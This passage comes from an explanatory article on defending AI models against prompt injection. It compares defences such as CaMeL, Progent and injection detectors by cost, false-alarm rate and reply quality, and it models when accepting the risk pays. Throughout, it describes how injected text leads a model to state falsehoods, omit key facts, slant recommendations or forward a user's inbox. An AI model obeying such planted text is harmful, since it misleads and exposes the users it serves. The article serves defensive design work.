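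| False statement | Name the document it came from | The statement |
| Omission | Offer the full document | The gap, unless the user reads the document |
| Slanted recommendation | List the pages and memories the model used | The recommendation |

Checks made when the reply is displayed can't detect a false statement, an omission or a slanted recommendation. A false invoice total of $50 looks like any other total. The companies in Microsoft's study have real websites, so a link check could correctly approve links to them. Restricting the reply to a choice among five suppliers doesn't help much, because a dishonest supplier wants to control only that choice.

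Omissions are especially hard to catch, because every sentence in the reply may be true. In one of Microsoft's hypothetical cases, a parent asks whether an online game is safe for an eight-year-old, and the assistant leaves out the unmoderated chat and the aggressive selling. The developer could reduce this risk by requiring every answer about children's games to include headings for chat, spending and age ratings, and having the program check that each heading has an entry. An attacker would then have to make the model write something false under a heading, which would at least give the parent a specific claim to check. This works only for questions whose important points the developer can list in advance.

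## How developers weigh the remaining risk against product quality

A developer who can't list the important points of an answer in advance has to choose between free prose, which an attacker might hijack, and fixed replies, which will often fail to answer the question. Many developers choose free prose and try to keep the risk low. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the safer designs would worsen the product, how often attacks succeed and how much harm a false reply does.

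### The case for accepting some risk

People ask assistants questions that no list of fixed replies covers. Someone with a letter from a landlord may want to know what it means, whether the deadline is unusual and how to reply politely. A program with eight fixed answers probably can't help with any of this. The user then waits for a member of staff, gives up, or pastes the letter into another company's chatbot, which may have weaker defences. In that last case, the fixed replies protect the first company without making the user any safer.

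When models write free-text replies, they misread documents and invent figures even without an attack. Developers release them anyway because most of the answers are useful. Developers can see a hijacked reply as one more kind of wrong answer. If training and a hardened prompt make it rare enough, preventing the last few cases may not be worth making every other reply worse. OpenAI expects the most intelligent models to resist manipulation better than a person would, but adds that this is "not always feasible or cost-effective" for every application.

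The comparison with ordinary errors has a weakness, though, because an attacker can pick the invoice and the false total that are most profitable. A model that misreads one invoice in a thousand by accident does so more or less at random, and most of those mistakes benefit nobody. A developer may therefore be able to tolerate a given rate of accidental errors but not the same rate of deliberate ones.

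In a post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He wants the people responsible for the risk to know that no product will remove it, and he warns against vendors who claim to "stop" injection.

The test sets no acceptable rate, so each organisation has to choose its own. It also applies to each use of a model separately, so the same assistant might pass when it summarises newsletters and fail when it tells a buyer whether a contract is safe to sign.

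### What stronger protection costs

The best-known measurements of this trade-off are for systems that protect an assistant's actions. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant for the median task. Allowing for the tasks it fails, that is roughly three times as many tokens per completed task, although the two sets of figures may come from different models.

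CaMeL also takes more work to set up. Its planner has to write the program that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs to know the format in advance, whereas an ordinary assistant can work out the format by reading the output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers had to add full descriptions of these formats before CaMeL could do a reasonable share of its tasks. The paper calls this a modest, one-time job, which seems fair for a company with twenty stable tools but less so for a product that connects to hundreds.

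*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models and counted how many tasks the assistant completed with no attack present. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. DRIFT, which restricts an agent to a plan and uses a model to look for conflicting instructions, lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, lowered scores by at most 7 points.

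Progent did much worse in a test by Narisetty and colleagues, where the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that sells agent security, and their test was small and has not been peer reviewed. They used a model with 7 billion parameters and eight tasks from each of three areas. The same model also wrote Progent's rules, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o for this. Success on banking tasks did not fall, but it fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on messaging tasks and from 56.3% to 28.5% on office tasks. The two studies most likely differ because a weak model writes poor rules, which then block legitimate steps. The 18-point loss is therefore a warning about low-cost deployments that rely on small models, and probably not the loss Progent normally causes.

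These figures don't measure the tokens or work that bounded replies require. Code that looks up a balance and prints it may use fewer tokens than a model that writes a paragraph, but the developer has to build and maintain the forms and deal with customers whose questions don't fit them.

### False alarms from detectors

A detector screens outside text and drops anything that looks like an injection. It is easier to install than CaMeL because the rest of the assistant stays the same. Its main drawback is that it also drops harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this for fifteen detectors. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each benchmark task with no model or attacker involved, so every output was harmless, and counted how many outputs each detector flagged.

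| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results are for AgentDojo, where a task involves about 3.5 tool outputs on average and a single false alarm stops it. If alarms were independent, a detector that flags 30% of outputs would stop about 1 − 0.7^3.5, or 71%, of tasks, which is close to the 69.1% for ProtectAI v2. An alarm rate that seems tolerable for a single document can therefore stop most tasks that involve several.

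The flagged outputs contained no instructions. In one task, a user asked the assistant to change a password and pay a bill, and the banking tool returned a short message confirming the new password. PIGuard gave that message the highest possible injection score.

Raising the score at which a detector blocks text may not help. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that detectors were highly confident about the harmless prompts they blocked, so changing the threshold would not let those prompts through. PIGuard caught 2.1% of the AgentDojo injections when Liu set its threshold to allow false alarms on only 1% of harmless outputs.

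The Horizon-Labs detector, trained on text from agents' tools, caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections at the same 1% false-alarm rate. But Liu used only fixed attacks, and he notes that an attacker who adapted to a detector would lower these figures.

Retraining a detector on the latest attacks can bring the false alarms back. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, the researchers retrained a detector on their own malicious pop-ups. It then stopped all of them, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% with one kind of agent and to 76.7% with another. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be refusing to summarise any email that contains a request, as most work emails do.

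### How much the replies themselves suffer

Task success is a poor measure of the quality of a chat reply. An agent that emails the wrong person fails its task, however well it writes, while a chat reply can be correct but unhelpful, or pleasant to read but wrong.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what users receive. The researchers gave models 805 general requests from the AlpacaEval2 benchmark, with no attack present. A judge based on GPT-4 compared each reply with one from an older GPT-4 model. The table shows how often the judge preferred the tested model's reply.

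| Defence | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 25.9% |
| Written reminder | 54.1% | 24.3% |
| Sandwiching | 54.2% | 22.4% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 53.1% | 22.6% |
| DataSentinel (a detector) | 53.6% | 25.4% |
| DataFilter | 54.1% | 26.2% |

The prompt-based defences barely changed the quality of GPT-4o's replies. All three made the smaller Llama model's replies slightly worse. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the differences to chance. But only 208 of the 805 requests included text for the model to read, such as a passage to edit. If spotlighting harmed only the replies to those requests, an overall loss of 3.3 points would mean a loss of about 13 points on those replies. A developer whose users mostly ask about documents should therefore test the defences on requests that include documents.

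DataSentinel cut GPT-4o's success on AgentDojo tasks from 81.4% to 36.6% but barely changed chat scores. Tool outputs often set off a detector, but simple requests rarely do. Losses in agent benchmarks may therefore overstate how much the same defence would degrade a chat assistant, at least if the assistant handles few outside documents.

Wang and colleagues propose DataFilter, a small model that deletes suspected injections and passes on the rest of the text. It added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds per task and left the quality of replies about the same. But a strong adaptive attack still succeeded 83% of the time, so the filter gave little protection against a determined attacker.

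The judge in this benchmark picks a preferred reply without checking whether a summary left out an important clause. The benchmark also doesn't compare free prose with fixed replies. It is plausible that free prose serves users better, but the claim rests mainly on how people use assistants, not on a measurement. A developer could test it by giving similar groups of customers each kind of reply, then recording how many had their question answered correctly, how many asked for a person and how many left.

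### Confirmations and restricted modes

Some products reduce the risk by asking the user to approve consequential actions. In Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the agent asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In ChatGPT, Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI also uses Safe Url for page visits in Atlas and searches in its Deep Research tool.

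Confirmations work only if people read them. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to study the next one. Narisetty and colleagues call this approval fatigue and point out that an attacker can also try to influence the person who approves. They don't measure how quickly users' attention drops, so it is hard to tell how many confirmations a product can show before they stop working.

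Asking users to confirm a reply may also do little good, because a false sentence may already have misled them by the time they have read it. The assistant could instead ask for permission before using text from an unknown sender, but it would have to ask for nearly every email summary, and users would soon learn to approve the requests without reading them.

Restricted modes limit what the assistant can reach. OpenAI recommends using Atlas's logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts, whenever a task doesn't need them. In this mode, a malicious page can't make the agent read the user's mail or spend their money, but it can still affect what the agent writes about the page.

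Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea of restriction into a general rule. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrusted input.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what the agent does. Meta gives the example of a spam email that tells an assistant to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one stops it.

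An attacker needs only the first property to hijack a reply. An assistant that reads public web pages and answers questions about them, with no private data and no tools except one that fetches pages, satisfies the rule and can still tell its user something false. Meta acknowledges this and lists misinformation in a reply among the "lower consequence outcomes" that the rule doesn't cover. Only giving up the first property, for instance by reading email only from trusted senders, would protect the reply, and even then a trusted friend might forward a stranger's text. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel called the rule a helpful heuristic but not a complete defence, because researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

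The rule's influence on actual products is hard to judge. Meta illustrates it with a hypothetical travel assistant, research assistant and internal coding agent, and names no product that follows it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, has a related aim and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

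### Fixed facts inside free replies

Developers can compromise by fixing the wording of high-stakes facts and letting the model write the rest of the reply freely. If a customer asks about cancelling a holiday, ordinary code can print the fee and the deadline in a box, and the model can write the cancellation instructions below it. The customer gets a readable answer without relying on the model for the two facts most likely to cost money.

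As with the solver's verdict, the model's free-text explanation can still undermine the figures in the box unless the model writes it from trusted material alone. If the model also draws on untrusted material, the developer can display the explanation separately and state that the figures take precedence, though some customers will believe whichever they prefer.

When code supplies the answer, Huang and Deng advise having reviewers check whether the formula matches the original question instead of rechecking the answer, which would only repeat what the program has already verified. In a customer-service product, staff would look for replies that correctly answer a question the customer didn't ask.

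Their advice comes from a research prototype, and it is unclear how many consumer assistants combine fixed facts with free text. Banks and airlines, however, have long displayed balances and fares from their own records without a language model.

### An example with numbers

A simple calculation shows how the decision depends on how serious an error would be. All the numbers in this example are invented except the two attack rates.

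A company's assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, and 100 of them include an injection. With a hardened prompt, the attacker hijacks 14% of those 100 at the rate Huang and Deng found for fixed attacks on small open models, or 43% at the rate they found for their best adaptive note. Each hijacked reply costs the company $200. The company could instead use fixed replies that no injection can alter, but 1% of conversations would then go to staff at $4 each.

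| | Free replies, 14% hijacked | Free replies, 43% hijacked | Fixed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked conversations | 14 | 43 | 0 |
| Extra conversations for staff | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Monthly cost | $2,800 | $8,600 | $40,000 |

Free replies are much cheaper at either rate. To find where the choice reverses, let a be the share of conversations that include an injection, h the share of those that the attacker hijacks, e the share of conversations that fixed replies send to staff, and c the cost of handling each one. The two options cost the same when the loss per hijack is

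L* = (e × c) / (a × h).

The number of conversations cancels out, so large and small companies with the same rates have the same threshold, L*. Here L* is about $2,860 at the 14% rate and $930 at the 43% rate. Fixed replies are cheaper above the threshold.

A better model raises the cost per hijack at which free replies stop being cheaper. Attackers in Gray Swan's tests beat Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. Those tests didn't measure hijacked replies, but if the same rate applied, the company would lose two conversations a month, and free replies would be cheaper until each hijack cost $20,000.

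The $200 is an average, and rare disasters can account for most of an average. Suppose that one hijack in a thousand costs $1 million and the rest cost $200. The average is then about $1,200, high enough to make fixed replies cheaper at the 43% rate. With 43 hijacks a month, such a disaster would happen on average once in almost two years, and until then the risk would look small in the company's own records.

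The company pays its staff, but the customer may bear most of the loss from a false reply. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore choose free prose too often, even if its estimates are accurate. To represent the customer's interests, the company has to include the customer's losses in L and count the time customers spend waiting for staff against fixed replies.

### When an attack starts to pay

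The least reliable number in the example is the 100 injections a month. The rate of accidental errors changes slowly unless the product changes, but attackers can increase the number of injections whenever they expect to gain from it. Once someone has written a text that works, copying it into more emails, reviews or web pages takes little effort, and other attackers may start using it too.

Roughly speaking, an attack pays if

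h × g > k,

where g is what the attacker gains from a hijacked reply and k is the cost of getting an injection into one more conversation. If g is $20 and k is $1, again imaginary numbers, the attack pays whenever more than 5% of injections succeed. At a 14% success rate the attacker gets back $2.80 for every dollar spent, and at 43% the return is $8.60. The attacker therefore has a good reason to plant more.

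If each hijack costs the company $200, free replies become the more expensive choice once injections reach about 1,430 a month at the 14% success rate, or 465 at the 43% rate. One successful campaign could produce that increase. An attacker who improved the text enough to raise the success rate from 14% to 43% would also triple the company's losses without planting more copies.

This reasoning also supports hardening. If the company can push the success rate below 5%, the attack in the example loses money and the attacker may stop, even though some injections would still work. Raising attackers' costs, which OpenAI gives as its aim, can therefore protect users without a complete fix. But the break-even rate falls as the attacker's possible gain rises. An attacker who gains $2,000 by getting a customer to use false payment details breaks even at a success rate of 0.05%, which is much harder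 to get below.

A company that accepts the risk therefore has to keep measuring it. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may show up before one succeeds. He mentions failed tool calls as an early sign. Attacks on replies may leave no such trace, since a hijacked summary looks like any other summary in a log. Regularly comparing a sample of replies with their source documents would give a better estimate, but at 14 hijacks in a million conversations, a random sample would have to be very large. Sampling only conversations that used outside documents would reduce the number needed.

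### Which replies to fix

The company can treat replies differently depending on whether code can supply the answer and how much harm an error would do.

| Reply | Can code supply the answer? | Cost of an error | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | Yes, from the ledger | A missed payment or an overdraft | Code prints the figure |
| Policy statement | Partly: code can print the approved text, but something has to choose the right clause | A lost claim, or a dispute about what the company promised | Code prints the clause, and the model explains it from trusted text |
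| Document summary | No | Small for a newsletter, large for a contract | Free prose next to the original, with a human reader for costly documents |
| Open advice | No | Small for choosing a film, large for medicine or investments | Free prose for cheap decisions, a qualified person for costly ones |

A balance is the easy case because most customers want the number and lose nothing when code prints it. Policy statements are harder because a customer can describe a situation that two clauses might cover. The program could show both clauses, or a question to establish which one applies, before it lets a model decide. Even if the model picks the wrong clause, the customer sees the company's real wording and may notice that it doesn't fit.

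Sorting conversations by topic can cost less than using either approach for all of them. Suppose that 200,000 of the million conversations are about balances, fees and similar facts, and that a hijacked reply costs $5,000 in those conversations and $200 in the other 800,000. Injections are equally common in both groups, and fixed replies still send 1% of conversations to staff.

| Design | Monthly cost at 14% hijacked | Monthly cost at 43% hijacked |
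|---|---|---|
| All free | $16,240 | $49,880 |
| All fixed | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Fixed for the costly facts, free for the rest | $10,240 | $14,880 |

Which of the first two designs ranks higher depends on how successful attackers are, but the mixed design is cheapest in both columns. Its advantage depends on the company already keeping the facts that are costly to get wrong in its own records, which is often the case in customer service.

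The assumption fails for a contract from an unknown supplier or a stranger's medical advice on a web page. An error could do serious harm, and no trusted record contains the answer. David C's test is most likely to rule out a language model in these cases, or at least relying on one alone. The developer could have the model point to the clauses worth reading and leave a lawyer to interpret them. But an injection might still steer the model away from the worst clause, so the lawyer would have to read the whole contract and the model would save little time. Many people who would like a contract summarised also have no lawyer. Some of them will use a general chatbot whatever the developer decides, and a refusal protects them only if it persuades them to get other help instead.
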